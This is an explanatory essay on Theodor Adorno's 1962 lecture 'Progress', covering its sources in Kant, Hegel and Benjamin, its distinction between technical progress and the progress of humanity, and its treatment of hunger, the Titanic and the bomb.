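# Adorno's essay "Progress" (1962): technical advance and the progress of humanity

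## The background to the lecture, 1940 to 1962

"Progress" ("Fortschritt") is a short, dense essay by the German philosopher Theodor W. Adorno, who first gave it as a lecture in 1962. It concerns two things that are both usually called progress. *Technical progress* is growth in skills, knowledge and control over nature. *Progress of humanity* would be an advance towards a rationally organised world society that is free of want and oppression and excludes no one. Adorno denied that technical progress amounts to progress of humanity, but he also thought it a mistake to give up on progress for that reason. This makes the essay harder to classify than most attacks on the idea.

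Adorno (1903–1969) had taught at the University of Frankfurt for only two years when the Nazis expelled him. He then lived in Oxford, New York and southern California before returning to Frankfurt in 1949. In 1958 he became director of the Institute for Social Research, the centre of the Marxist-influenced social theory known as the Frankfurt School (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Theodor W. Adorno*). Distrust of progress runs through nearly all his work. However, as Lowy and Varikas (1992) point out in *A crítica do progresso em Adorno*, he treated the subject systematically only in the 1962 lecture.

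### The idea Adorno inherited

The idea of progress that concerned Adorno dates from the eighteenth century, according to the historian Reinhart Koselleck, whose account Socha (2021) summarises in *Notas sobre o progresso em Adorno (ainda)*. Ancient writers could speak of an advance in a particular art or science, but they saw the rise and decline of political communities as a cycle. Medieval Christians spoke of the soul's progress towards God, while the earthly kingdom decayed. People began to expect an open and better future on earth, for humanity in general, only in the eighteenth century. Decline then no longer counted as the equal opposite of progress, because Enlightenment writers could treat any setback as a step that would speed up later advances.

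Immanuel Kant gave this expectation a philosophical form in 1784, in his "Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Purpose". A *universal history* tells the whole human past as one connected course with a direction. Kant thought that human capacities could develop fully only in society and over many generations. But people in society compete and quarrel as well as cooperate, which Kant called their antagonism. He did not regret it, because rivalry drives people out of idleness. It also makes life without law unbearable, and so pushes them towards a just constitution, under which each person has as much freedom as is compatible with everyone else's and an irresistible power enforces the limits. Kant expected the misery of war to eventually drive states into a league in the same way. Adorno quotes Kant's passage on the just constitution at length in the lecture, which Gabriel Cohn translated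 into Portuguese as *Progresso* (Adorno, 1992).

Kant presented all this as a hope that could reasonably guide a historian. G. W. F. Hegel was more confident. In his lectures on the philosophy of history, a few decades later, he argued that history is the growth of freedom and of people's awareness of it, and that reason, which he called the "world spirit", works itself out through events. Individuals need not intend this, because their ambitions and wars serve ends they do not see. Hegel called this the cunning of reason. Lowy and Varikas recall the best-known illustration: when Napoleon rode into Hegel's city, Hegel believed he had seen the world spirit on horseback.

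Both philosophers held that conflict drives improvement. But if war and oppression bring about freedom, then the people they crush are part of the plan, and it is hard to say that anything went wrong. By 1940, war and oppression in Europe had made this a practical problem.

### Benjamin's theses

Walter Benjamin, a literary critic and close friend of Adorno, wrote his last major text, *On the Concept of History* (1940), in exile in France, some months before he died on the Spanish border while fleeing the Nazis. The text, also known in English as *Theses on the Philosophy of History*, is a series of short numbered theses. Benjamin directs much of his anger at the German Social Democrats, who had claimed to represent progress and had failed to stop Hitler.

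In the thirteenth thesis, Benjamin criticizes three beliefs about progress that he attributes to the Social Democrats: that it is the progress of humanity itself and not only of its skills and knowledge, that it is endless, and that nobody can stop it. He thinks each belief is open to attack, but his main target is their shared assumption that humanity moves through time as if through an empty and uniform medium, in which each year only adds to the last.

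People often summarize this thesis as the complaint that the Social Democrats mistook progress in skills and knowledge for progress of humanity. Adorno read it this way in 1962, and the summary is fair, though it is not quite what Benjamin wrote. Benjamin makes the complaint more explicitly in the eleventh thesis, where he objects that the party's theorists, who believed that technical development was carrying the workers along, saw the advances in the mastery of nature but missed the regression of society.

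In the eighth thesis, Benjamin argues that fascism has a chance partly because its opponents, in the name of progress, treat it as a historical norm. Someone who is amazed that such things are "still" possible in the twentieth century has assumed that society improves as time passes.

The ninth thesis contains the image that made the text famous, an angel of history based on the figure in Paul Klee's picture *Angelus Novus*. The angel faces the past. Where people see a chain of events, he sees a single catastrophe that keeps heaping wreckage at his feet. He would like to stay, wake the dead and repair what is broken, but a storm from Paradise has caught in his wings and drives him backwards into the future while the heap grows. Benjamin ends: "That which we call progress, is this storm."

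Benjamin's storm is an image of progress rather than an argument about it, and it leaves out benefits such as vaccines and full granaries. He hopes for an interruption of the storm, for the sake of the dead as much as the living. In the twelfth thesis he writes that the oppressed class completes the work of emancipation in the name of generations of the downtrodden, an idea that the Social Democrats disliked from the beginning. His hope draws on the theological idea of *redemption*, a final release from suffering and injustice. In the second thesis he holds that nobody can picture happiness without it. Adorno later found the same idea surviving in the secular notion of progress, which is one reason he kept the word "progress" when his friend seemed ready to give it up.

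### Dialectic of Enlightenment

Adorno and Max Horkheimer, the Institute's director since 1930, wrote their own account of the disaster in California during the war. They circulated a duplicated version in 1944 and, after toning down its Marxist vocabulary, published the book as *Dialectic of Enlightenment* with Querido in Amsterdam in 1947. In the preface, Horkheimer and Adorno (2002) set out to explain why humanity was sinking into a new barbarism "instead of entering a truly human state". They use "enlightenment" to mean the advance of thought in general, from Homer onwards, not only the eighteenth-century movement.

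Horkheimer and Adorno start their explanation with fear. Early people live at the mercy of a nature they do not understand, and they try to influence it through ritual and sacrifice. Sacrifice already involves calculation, since one thing can stand in for another, such as an animal for a daughter. They mean this when they say, in the first thesis of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, that myth is already enlightenment. Science has the same aim but far better means. Francis Bacon, whom they take as its spokesman, wanted systematic enquiry to make human beings the masters of nature. Earlier inventions such as printing, artillery and the compass had come about more by chance.

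To control things, however, people have to reason about them as interchangeable instances of general laws and disregard whatever is particular about them. They also have to control themselves. The book's example is Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without following them. The rowers, whose ears are plugged, go on working. Odysseus subdues his own impulses and commands the labour of others at the same time. In Adorno's writings, *domination of nature* means control of both the outer world and people's own impulses, which he links to the domination of people by people.

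The last step is about modern society, where rising productivity creates the conditions for a more just world but also gives a disproportionate advantage to the groups that control the machinery. Horkheimer and Adorno write that individuals are better provided for than ever, yet count for nothing before the apparatus that provides for them. People now experience the world they have made as fate, as they once experienced the power of the gods. This is the basis of the second thesis, that enlightenment reverts to mythology. Horkheimer and Adorno saw fascism, with its technically educated followers, as proof that progress was turning into regression.

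The book's argument depends most on the step from ruling things to ruling people, for which Horkheimer and Adorno give two rather different reasons. The first is the nature of controlling reason itself, which their reading of Odysseus illustrates but does not really establish. The second is who owns and runs the apparatus. This is an ordinary sociological claim and much easier to defend, but it means that a different arrangement of power could break the connection. They do not choose between the two. *Der Fortschritt der Kritischen Theorie* finds a related limit in their picture of capitalism, which runs from a liberal phase to a monopoly phase and has little room for new ways of producing that might arise within capitalism.

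In the preface, Horkheimer and Adorno say they have no doubt that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightened thinking, so the book can hardly be the rejection of reason that readers have often taken it for. They warn against leaving the destructive side of progress for its enemies to consider, and they hope to prepare a better concept of enlightenment, one free of blind domination. The title is also evidence that they do not reject reason, because Adorno calls a concept *dialectical* when its opposed sides produce and depend on each other, so that neither can be dropped. For him, the reason that dominates is also the only thing that could see through domination. Kettner (2021), in *Pokrok čili ustavičný odpor vůči regresu*, argues on these grounds that the book and the lecture share a single aim, against the critic Peter Uwe Hohendahl, who sees a break between them. Kettner's case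 seems sound about the aim, though he concedes that only in 1962 did Adorno work out in detail why the concept of progress was worth keeping.

Adorno also took up Hegel's remark about seeing the world spirit on horseback, in the person of Napoleon, in *Minima Moralia*, a book of short reflections from his wartime exile. Adorno wrote that he too had seen the world spirit, not on horseback but "on the wings of a rocket", in Lowy and Varikas's rendering. The English version of their article takes its title from the line, *'The world spirit on the fins of a rocket'*. Adorno was thinking of Hitler's robot bombs, which flew without a pilot and combined technical perfection with complete blindness. He took them as a refutation of Hegel's philosophy of history. The image does bring out that nobody is steering history, though strictly speaking a weapon cannot refute a philosophy, and Hegel's already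 accounted for mass slaughter.

### Münster, 1962

Adorno gave his lecture at the Seventh German Congress of Philosophy (Rensmann 2024, *Antinomies of Progress*), which met in Münster in the autumn of 1962. The theme of the congress was philosophy and the question of progress, and Kuhn and Wiedmann (1964) published the proceedings in Munich under that title, *Die Philosophie und die Frage nach dem Fortschritt*.

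Progress was official doctrine in East Germany, and the philosophers' congress drew a response there. At a congress of the SED, the ruling party, a speaker told the delegates that the West German philosophers had declared progress to be a doom and a mere idea, and that the opponents of socialism had nothing to offer for the future (SED 1963). The remark is worthless as an account of Adorno, who spent part of his lecture attacking people who sneer at the belief in progress. But it shows how easily listeners could take any criticism of progress as support for one side in the Cold War.

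Those camps were also building nuclear weapons. Schwarz (2025), in *I will leave that to you for further thought*, describes 1961–62 as the height of the Cold War and reports that Adorno called the arms race "insanity". The nuclear threat lasted throughout the period and was the general context for Adorno's remarks on the bomb in the lecture.

Schwarz also helps to explain why the text is so difficult to read. Adorno improvised many of his public lectures from keywords and generally refused to print them, because he thought speech could never meet the standards he set for writing. But he printed "Progress" in 1964 and again in 1969, in the collection *Catchwords* (*Stichworte*), so he presumably regarded it as finished writing. Eric Krakauer translated it into English in the 1980s. Henry W. Pickford's translation, which most English-language scholars now quote, appeared in Adorno's *Critical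 Models* (1998). Columbia University Press issued a new edition of that book in 2005, with an introduction by Lydia Goehr.

Two more of the lecture's terms come from this history. *Catastrophe* means the total disaster that would end the human species, and the word also recalls Auschwitz. In the same autumn, Adorno wrote that progress should mean, in the crudest terms, that no one goes hungry any more and that there is no more torture and no more Auschwitz. The *global subject* is humanity able to act as one self-aware agent. Kant had left the direction of history to nature and Hegel to the world spirit, but Adorno thought that only humanity itself could avert the catastrophe, and that humanity in this sense did not yet exist.

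## What the 1962 essay means by progress

Adorno opens by refusing to define progress. He thinks that people who won't use the word until they know what is progressing, towards what and compared with what, however careful they sound, break up a concept whose parts belong together. He accuses such pedants of helping to keep the world bad, because they forbid the question that people caught up in that world most want to ask, which is whether there is any progress.

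People who ask about progress hope, Adorno says, that things will finally get better and that they will be able to breathe again. They cannot say exactly what a better state would be like, because everyone feels the misery of the present but nobody has the word that would release them from it. Still, they know vaguely but surely what they mean by progress, and Adorno accepts that they will use the word loosely.

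"Progress of what?" is a good question, and Adorno dismisses it a bit too quickly. He relies on it himself shortly afterwards, when he separates progress in skills from the progress of humanity. His objection is stronger against people who ask the question and then treat each answer as a separate subject. They could find gains in medicine, transport and law without noticing that humanity was about to destroy itself.

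In the autumn of 1962, Adorno gave his own rough version of progress, writing that there should be no more hunger, torture or Auschwitz. *Telos 155 (Summer 2011)*, an introduction to a journal issue on Adorno, quotes the remark more fully. Only then, Adorno wrote, would the idea of progress be free from lies, and he added that it is "not a progress of consciousness", a criticism of Hegel. These sentences are not in the lecture. They come from the end of an essay by Adorno's biographer Detlev Claussen, "Malentendu? Adorno: A History of Misunderstandings", whose title appears in Telos Press' *On Adorno and Misunderstandings*. The introduction gives no original source for the remark, so it is safer to read it as a comment on the lecture's argument than as a step in it.

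### Catastrophe and hunger

For Adorno, serious thinking about progress now comes down to "whether humanity is capable of preventing catastrophe", in the translation that Rensmann quotes. He writes that the forms of humanity's own "global societal constitution" threaten its life. The danger comes from the way people have organised the world, and no single country can put it right. He concludes that the possibility of progress now rests entirely with a global subject. He kept to this order when he returned to the material in his 1964–65 lectures, published as *History and Freedom* (Adorno 2006), where he discusses catastrophe and the global subject before Kant, Benjamin and Augustine.

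The persistence of want had long seemed to discredit the idea of progress. Adorno thought that by 1962 technology had advanced far enough that nobody on earth needed to go hungry any more. A famine after a failed harvest is partly a misfortune, but when the world can grow and ship enough food, people starve because they can't afford it or because a border keeps it from reaching them. This helps explain why Adorno says that want and oppression form a unity, and why he thinks that whether they continue depends on whether world society is organised rationally.

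Adorno offers no figures for this claim, and he separates technical means from social organisation too neatly. Getting grain to a remote district before people die takes forecasting, storage and accounting, which are skills just as farming is. A weaker version of the claim still holds, which is that more skill of the same kind will not by itself feed people whom the existing arrangements leave out.

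Adorno acknowledges that things have improved. He lists the moves from hunting and gathering to farming, from slavery to formal freedom, and from the fear of demons to reason, along with protection against famine and epidemics, and he says that the idea of progress would be empty without them. He complains that the whole itself has so far not moved forward, although everything within it does.

### A humanity that does not exist yet

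In the lecture, "humanity" can mean all the people alive, who could all die, or a global subject made up of people able to act together, which does not exist. Older theories of progress conflated the two. They treated humanity as a single subject that was already progressing and asked how far it had got. Adorno replies that progress "would be the very establishment of humanity in the first place", as Rensmann quotes him, and that the prospect of this opens up in the face of extinction. He does not explain why a threat should help, but perhaps it is because people who share little else would share that fate. Adorno also concludes that universal history cannot be rescued, since there has never been a single subject whose history it could tell.

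Adorno follows Kant's essay on history in asking about the whole species, not one nation or one art. He also admires Kant's thought that conflict drives people towards a just order. He takes this to mean that unfreedom makes freedom possible, and he half accepts it, because the long oppression that held people back also developed the minds that could recognise that oppression. But Kant said that nature intends the just order, which presupposes that nature has reason. Adorno thinks that people who credit nature with reason are projecting their own ordering minds onto it. He also objects that Kant's just constitution joins freedom to an irresistible power, so domination remains in Kant's picture of its end. This objection is rather hasty, because even a decent society would presumably have to stop someone from seizing the food, and Adorno does not say how it would do so without power.

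The distinction between the two humanities also shapes Adorno's reading of Benjamin. He takes the thirteenth thesis as a complaint about confusing the two kinds of progress, though it can sound like a rejection of human progress altogether. This reading lets him argue that Benjamin did not want to remove the progress of humanity from philosophy. As evidence, he cites Benjamin's view that happiness is inseparable from redemption, and he takes this to mean the happiness of generations not yet born.

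This reading is sympathetic to Benjamin but somewhat distorts him. Benjamin complained in the twelfth thesis that the Social Democrats had cast the workers as redeemers of future generations, when their strength came from the memory of enslaved ancestors. Adorno turns Benjamin's hope, which was largely for the dead, into a hope for the unborn. The idea is more his than Benjamin's, but he needs it if preventing extinction is to count as progress.

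Adorno's simplest account of humanity is that it excludes nothing. He contrasts this with Schiller's "Ode to Joy", which Beethoven set in his Ninth Symphony. Schiller invites everyone who can call even one soul on earth their own to join the celebration, and tells anyone who has never managed it to steal away weeping. He thus excludes people because they are unloved, in the name of a love that is supposed to include everyone. Adorno remarks that the verb "steal" adds a hint of property and crime to the humiliation. He thinks Schiller unintentionally revealed the truth about the middle-class idea of humanity, which claims to include everyone but belongs only to some, and he compares those sent away to the uninvited guests at the wicked feasts in old stories.

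The point does not depend on the poem. If people have to pass a test to belong, whether of love, wealth or education, those who fail are still human beings, so the group that passes is not humanity. Adorno also says that a society without any such limiting principle would no longer be a "totality", meaning a whole that forces its members to fit. This is harder to accept, because a society that excludes no one will still contain people who want to exclude others, and it is difficult to see how it could deal with them without some limit that binds everybody. His criticism of Kant has the same problem.

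### Augustine's two cities

Adorno traces the confusion about humanity back to antiquity. The Stoics imagined a world state that included everyone, and the Roman Empire could easily use this idea. An existing power so took the place of a humanity that did not yet exist.

Augustine, who wrote *The City of God* in the early fifth century, separated the earthly city from the heavenly one. He saw history as a struggle between them that was moving towards the kingdom of heaven. This movement was possible only because Christ had already redeemed humanity. In Adorno's account, later philosophers kept the idea that humanity advances through history, while the belief in redemption faded. Progress then belonged entirely to the earthly city, and whatever happened to exist there acquired a religious aura.

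Adorno argues that progress can be equated with neither redemption nor the actual course of history. If progress simply is redemption, an intervention from outside the world, then it has nothing to do with time, and the word loses any meaning that people could grasp. If progress is the actual course of history, people end up worshipping history and counting the very things that obstruct progress as examples of it, as Hegel did with wars. Adorno credits Augustine with seeing that redemption and history cannot exist without each other or within each other, so they stay in tension.

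A secular reader can take redemption here as a standard that history has to meet but that cannot come from history itself. Perhaps justice could serve as that standard instead, and Adorno never really shows that it could not. The dilemma remains with either standard, and it explains why his verdict is so oddly balanced. He writes that too little good has power in the world for anyone to assert that the world is progressing, but that without progress there would be no trace of good at all.

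### "Progress occurs where it ends"

The essay draws on the argument about the domination of nature from *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. People control nature to survive. But the urge to survive is itself natural, so a species that only extends its control is obeying nature even as it seems to rule it. Adorno calls this condition a spell, which he defined in *History and Freedom* as "the eternal sameness of the historical process".

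"Progress" describes progress as stepping out of the spell, including the spell of progress itself. Humanity would become aware that it is part of nature and would end its domination of nature, through which nature continues to dominate it. Adorno writes, "In this way it could be said that progress occurs where it ends" (in the translation that Rensmann uses).

The paradox comes partly from using one word for both technical progress and the progress of humanity. In simple terms, the progress of humanity begins when technical progress stops being a compulsion. This does not mean that people should stop inventing things. Adorno rules out a return to earlier conditions and says that only the forces of progress can repair the damage that progress does. This simplification leaves out his insistence that reason is a single capacity that has to turn on itself. He did not think people could discard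 a bad part that dominates and keep a good part that makes peace. He pictures a giant who wakes from an immemorial sleep, starts to move and tramples everything in his path. He says this rough awakening is still humanity's only chance of growing up.

Adorno ends the lecture more soberly. He says one can imagine a state in which the category of progress loses its meaning, but which is not one of universal regression. Progress would then turn into resistance to "the perpetual danger of relapse". He adds that progress is this resistance at every stage, not trust in a steady climb. It follows that progress can always be lost. A country that has abolished torture can bring it back, so its people have to keep doing whatever they did to abolish it.

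According to *Der Fortschritt der Kritischen Theorie*, Critical Theory retains only a minimalist idea of progress, which is to prevent humanity from destroying itself and to end hunger and fear. This description fits the end of the lecture, and it fits the remark from the autumn of 1962 even better. It fits less well with the demand for a humanity that excludes no one, which is about as large as a demand can be. Adorno seems to have believed that people could not secure the minimal aims without meeting this larger demand.

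### Why better people would not be enough

Adorno argues that the gap that matters lies between technical power and social institutions. He rejects the common view that machines have improved while human beings have not, and that the cure must therefore begin inside each person. That view assumes that society runs directly on what people are like, but the institutions people have made become independent of them and confront them as a second nature. A generous grain dealer still has to sell to whoever pays most, or he will go out of business, and the market price would stay the same if a saint took over his firm. Adorno says that human nature is only one element in progress, and certainly not the most important one today.

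Adorno also distrusts the political effects of treating progress as inward. In Augustine, nobody can tell which of the two cities a living person belongs to, so progress becomes partly invisible and inward. Adorno follows the philosopher Karl Heinz Haag in arguing that this makes it possible to hand the visible world over to secular rulers and to recommend Christianity as a support for the state, as Luther later did. He also argues that the inner life people set against history is itself a product of history.

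Yet Adorno's account of progress still requires some change in people. Earlier in the lecture he quotes the Viennese writer Peter Altenberg, who predicted that cruelty to horses would stop once passers-by became so irritable and decadent that they lost control of themselves and shot the coachmen. Adorno is reminded of Nietzsche, who cursed pity and then broke down at the sight of a coachman beating his horse. Altenberg's passers-by can no longer suppress what they feel, though they have not reformed any institution. Adorno takes such decadence seriously as a mirage of a progress that has not yet begun, but he also says that it confuses the happiness of a privileged few with utopia.

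Adorno returns to the problem when he says that the way out is blocked now because people's spontaneity, their capacity to act without prompting, is starting to wither. The French existentialists hoped that individuals could supply it by an act of decision. Adorno sees this hope as an expression of despair, yet finds even that too optimistic, since society shapes the people who would have to decide. This is consistent with what he says about the grain dealer, but makes it harder to see where change could start.

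### Is the argument circular?

Adorno says that only a global subject can avert the catastrophe, and that people would avert it by organising world society rationally. But this subject would come into being only with that organisation, so humanity seems to have to exist already in order to create itself.

Part of this circle is harmless, because averting the catastrophe and becoming a humanity could be one process. Strangers in a leaking boat can become a crew by bailing it out, without having been one before they began. But they can see the water and each other, while the world's population is not in that position, and someone still has to start the process.

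Adorno's answer is scattered through the lecture, and some parts are better than others. He relies mainly on reason. He argues that because the domination of nature developed reason, people already have the capacity to criticise domination. By reflecting on reason, they can see that it is a kind of conduct rather than detached observation, so reason's self-reflection "would be its transition to praxis", or action, as quoted in The Anarchist Library's *Some Reflections on Theodor W. Adorno's Account of Progress* (2010). This identifies a capacity but not who will use it, and someone can understand that thinking is a form of conduct without knowing what to do next.

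Adorno is more helpful when he says that technical progress and true progress touch in every relief of persistent suffering and in the prevention of the final disaster. A vaccination campaign, for example, can relieve suffering before a global subject exists. He also holds that each small disturbance of the general delusion matters for its possible end. But he gives no reason to think that such steps accumulate. They might equally make a bad order more bearable and help it to last, a worry he could hardly dismiss, having co-written *Dialectic of Enlightenment*.

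Adorno also argues that people made institutions and can revoke them, however rigid and powerful they look, and that society is too full of conflict to make people fit it as completely as they do in the negative utopias of fiction. This is probably his strongest point, because it shows that the present order is not fate, though it does not show that anyone is in a position to change it.

A Hegelian would say that such a possibility is only a wish. Hegel considered something really possible only when all its conditions were in place, as when an acorn is going to grow into an oak. Macdonald, in *What Would Be Different*, replies on Adorno's behalf that there are also blocked possibilities, which history has made real and society suppresses. His example is an end to hunger in an age of unprecedented wealth. The reply works well for hunger, because the food and the ships exist and the obstacles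 can be identified. It works less well for the global subject, because what is missing is the agent who would remove the obstacles, and calling that agent "blocked" does not help anyone find it.

The claim that only a global subject can avert the catastrophe may also be false. In October 1962, the American and Soviet governments drew back from nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba by bargaining with each other. Adorno could answer that they merely postponed the disaster, since both sides kept their weapons and their reasons for using them. That is true, but the claim then depends largely on whether averting the catastrophe means getting through the next crisis or making such crises impossible. Only the second seems to need a united humanity. Governments that distrust each other already exist, and they may sometimes be enough to get through a crisis.

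## Technical mastery and the bomb, 1962 to 1966

The same technical progress that produced the missiles in Cuba had, in Adorno's view, made hunger unnecessary. He did not conclude that people should return to a world with less technology, nor did he expect more technology to save them.

### A single reason

Adorno calls progress dialectical in the strict sense because the same faculty of reason that dominates nature could also make peace with it. An engineer who plans a dam has to compare cases, work out consequences and notice contradictions. She needs the same abilities to see that the dam will flood a village, or to ask who wants the electricity.

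Adorno finds support for this in Kant. In one part of his philosophy, Kant treats nature as a chain of mechanical causes, which is how it looks to someone who wants to control it. In another part, he describes a power of judgement that approaches nature in a more conciliatory way. Adorno admires Kant for insisting that the same faculty of reason does both. He thinks Hegel lost this insight, because reason in Hegel's philosophy has no limit and ends up absorbing everything.

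The limit matters because people control things by classifying them, which means treating different things as the same. A forester who records a wood as so many cubic metres of timber leaves out the birds and the villagers who gather mushrooms there. Adorno calls what is left out the non-identical and says it suffers an injustice. The forester applies reason to reason when she notices that she made the record for a purpose and that there is more to the wood than it shows, though she will probably still need the record.

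This is a good argument that nobody can end domination by giving up reason. It does not show that reflection leads people to end it, since the forester may use her discovery to sell mushroom permits. Adorno also says that only reason could abolish domination, which is hard to reconcile with his respect for Altenberg's passers-by, who shoot the coachmen because their nerves give way.

Adorno takes a similar view of technique in art. He thinks a Mozart quartet is both better made than a symphony of the earlier Mannheim school and better altogether. He is much less sure that the painters of the High Renaissance, with their command of perspective, surpassed the supposedly primitive painters before them. Yet he says that anyone who defended gold backgrounds against perspective in the early Renaissance would have been wrong as well as reactionary, because the inner logic of the paintings had come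 to require perspective.

### The *Titanic*

Adorno uses the *Titanic* as his main example of why going back is no remedy. The liner hit an iceberg on its first voyage in April 1912 and sank, killing about 1,500 people. Adorno is answering people who recall the sinking with satisfaction as the first blow to the idea of progress. He argues that the accident led to measures that protected sea voyages for the next half century. These measures, which he does not list, included lifeboat places for everyone on board, a continuous radio watch and an ice patrol in the North Atlantic.

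He also says that the principle of progress caused the accident, since nothing could be more progressive than the race for the Blue Riband, the honour for the fastest Atlantic crossing. Adorno (2011) concludes in *Note on Progress* that the devastation wrought by progress can be made good, "if at all, only by its own forces" (Pickford's translation). A return to sail would not have helped, since icebergs also sank sailing ships, which had no radio to call for rescue.

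Adorno's history is slightly inaccurate. The *Titanic*'s owners had built it for size and comfort, and it was too slow to take the speed record from a rival line's fastest ships. But it was steaming at speed through waters where other ships had reported ice, as liners on a timetable commonly did, so competition is still part of the explanation. The protection was also incomplete. In January 1959, the Danish ship *Hans Hedtoft* struck an iceberg off Greenland and sank with all 95 people on board.

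Everyone aboard the *Hans Hedtoft* died, but people ashore could learn from the disaster and had time to change the rules before the next voyage. A war that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it.

Adorno partly allows for this. The words "if at all" qualify his claim, although Cohn's Portuguese translation omits them and makes the damage always reparable. Adorno also speaks of averting the ultimate disaster, so he knew that the worst case calls for prevention. But the *Titanic* is an example of learning after the event, and he never explains how people could learn to prevent something they cannot survive even once.

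Adorno gave the lecture on 22 October 1962, and that evening in Washington President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba. In 1963, after the crisis, the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line to each other and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They had learned something from a near miss. People can learn this way, though less reliably than from an actual disaster, because those who escape may decide that the danger was never very great.

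### Growth without change

According to Adorno, improvements such as safer ships leave society as a whole where it was. He explains this through exchange, which he considers the basic principle of market society. In a fair exchange, each side gives as much as it gets, so the two acts cancel out. If all exchange were like this, Adorno says, everyone would be back where they started. Yet market societies grow enormously. Following Marx, he says they grow because the more powerful party has long been getting more than it gives.

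Suppose a mill owner employs ten workers at 60 marks a day each, which is the going rate and what a worker needs to live on. By the standards of the market, the owner cheats nobody. After the cost of materials, each worker adds 100 marks a day to the value of the cloth. The owner pays out 600 marks in wages, takes in 1,000 and keeps 400. If he spends 100 on himself and 300 on hiring, he can employ fifteen workers the next day. He then pays 900, takes in 1,500 and keeps 600.

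The mill has grown by half, but each worker still gets 60 marks for work that adds 100, and still has only another day's work to sell the next morning. If the owner had paid the original ten workers 100 marks each, his wages would have totaled 1,000 marks, the same amount he took in. The exchange would have been equal, and the mill would have stayed the same size.

Adorno concludes that market society progresses only by breaking its promise of equal exchange. He does not want to abandon the promise, because justice would be impossible without it. If exchange were truly equal, he says, exchange itself would disappear, so true progress would consist partly in keeping the promise.

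The calculation holds only if the workers add the whole 100 marks. Most economists would object that the owner supplies the mill, waits for his money and may lose it. People can also gain from an equal exchange, as when a baker with too much bread and a shoemaker with too many shoes swap at equal prices. Adorno's claim that nothing has happened is true of the total value of the goods, but they are now more useful to the people who have them.

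Better techniques also bring growth of their own. Resch and Steinert (2009) describe a cycle in which a producer first makes an extra profit, competition then forces producers to raise productivity, and finally some capital is destroyed and the remaining firms accept a lower return. Progress would mean that such cycles have a direction, so that people can produce the necessities of life with less labour. In the mill, a better loom might raise each worker's output from 100 marks to 150 and the wage from 60 to 90. The owner would still keep 40 percent of the output, but the worker would eat better.

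Adorno could accept all this and still say that the owner decides what the mill makes and whom to dismiss. This claim is weaker than saying that growth comes from unequal exchange, but it is easier to defend, and it is enough for his charge that people have made progress into a fetish, something they have made and then treat as if it had a power of its own. Adorno says that this fetish reinforces the restriction of progress to techniques. The mill's accounts record the extra workers and the faster loom but not who gives the orders, so someone who relies on the accounts alone will see steady progress and mistake technical advance for the progress of humanity.

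Adorno thinks Marx was more careful. Marx seems to have avoided the word "progress", and he admitted that society could fall back into barbarism.

### "Satanic" progress

Technical progress includes progress in weapons, so a bomb that kills more people is a technical improvement. People who despise the idea of progress can point to it as proof that they are right. Adorno mentions the bomb while attacking these people, who argue that because there has been no progress so far, there cannot be any. Some present the dreary repetition of history as a message from Being, a dig at the philosopher Martin Heidegger and his followers. Others adapt the doctrine of original sin to argue that human corruption justifies domination. Adorno accuses them of siding with horror and thinking themselves deep for it.

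Adorno replies by first conceding that progress from the slingshot to the megaton bomb is a satanic mockery. (Cohn's Portuguese translation has a stone instead of a slingshot.) But he adds that people can envisage a condition without any violence only in the age of the bomb.

Adorno does not say why. He may mean that a society able to build the bomb is also able to feed everyone, which would remove an old reason for fighting. This fits what he says about hunger at the start of the lecture. Or he may mean that a weapon that would also kill its users makes war pointless. But that is the logic of deterrence, which works by threatening violence. Even the first explanation does not explain why violence would disappear altogether, since people in well-fed countries still kill each other out of jealousy.

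Adorno also treats contempt for progress as a later ideology of the same class that had once boasted of it. In his account, the middle class used the idea of progress against a stagnant order while it was politically oppressed. Once in power, it could not achieve its own ideals of freedom and justice without abolishing the order it now ruled, so it counted missed opportunities as achievements. In the age of imperialism it gave up this optimism and adopted despair.

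Adorno rarely discussed nuclear war. Berlin, in *How the World Really Ends*, finds this relative silence striking, but thinks it usefully draws attention to the everyday processes that could lead to the bomb's use. Berlin adds that Adorno avoided expressions such as "the nuclear age", although the lecture's reference to the age of the bomb comes close.

### The lectures of 1964–65

Adorno returned to the material in Frankfurt in the winter of 1964–65, in the course *History and Freedom*. He normally kept his teaching apart from his research, but by then his duties left him so little time to write that he drew three successive courses from *Negative Dialectics*, the book he was working on. Adorno (2006) told his students that a professor in this position develops "a certain peasant cunning". He reworked the 1962 essay in lectures 15 to 18, which he placed between the lectures on history and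 those on freedom because he regarded progress as the link between the two subjects.

Adorno brought up the bomb in the first lecture, which survives only in his notes and a student's. He said that the atom bomb and the gas chamber have "certain catastrophic similarities". People might once have thought of Genghis Khan as a natural calamity, he said, but the horrors of the twentieth century had grown out of the dynamics of modern history.

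In the second lecture Adorno was harsher about progress than in the *Titanic* passage, where a disaster leads to a benefit. He said that in present society every progressive act comes at the expense of individuals or groups, who "fall under the wheels" (quoted in *Notes on Adorno's "History and Freedom"*, 2018). He said reason might one day become aware of itself and so bring about change, but had not yet reached that stage. His claim about every progressive act is surely too strong, since it is hard to say who was harmed when ships began to carry enough lifeboats.

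Adorno also advised his students to keep a certain distance from history, because people who stand too close see only details and those who stand too far away use concepts too large to fit the material. The blog post *History and the bomb* places this advice below the best-known sentence of *Negative Dialectics*, in which Adorno views history from very far away.

Adorno's warning about pessimism in the first lecture also bears on that sentence. He said that wholesale pessimism ends up helping particular evils because it implies that any attempt to change the world must fail. He was criticizing Arthur Schopenhauer and Oswald Spengler, who had compared cultures to plants that grow and decay, but he extended the warning to negative philosophies of history in general.

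### "Universal history" in *Negative Dialectics*

In Dennis Redmond's translation of *Negative Dialectics*, Adorno (2001) writes that no universal history leads "from savagery to humanity", but that one does lead "from the slingshot to the H-bomb". English translations of the weapon's name differ. *History and the bomb* has "megaton bomb", while the philosopher Brian O'Connor (2008), in *Adorno*, a chapter on Adorno's philosophy of history, cites the same page but has "atom bomb". Adorno's word was *Megabombe*, so "atom bomb" is too weak. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, whereas a megaton is a million tons, a force that requires a hydrogen bomb.

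In the 1962 lecture, Adorno concedes the point about weapons to an opponent, then says that the age of the bomb makes it possible to hope for a condition without violence. In the 1966 book, the bomb comes last and that hope is missing. The subject also changes from progress to universal history, which he had said in 1962 could not be rescued.

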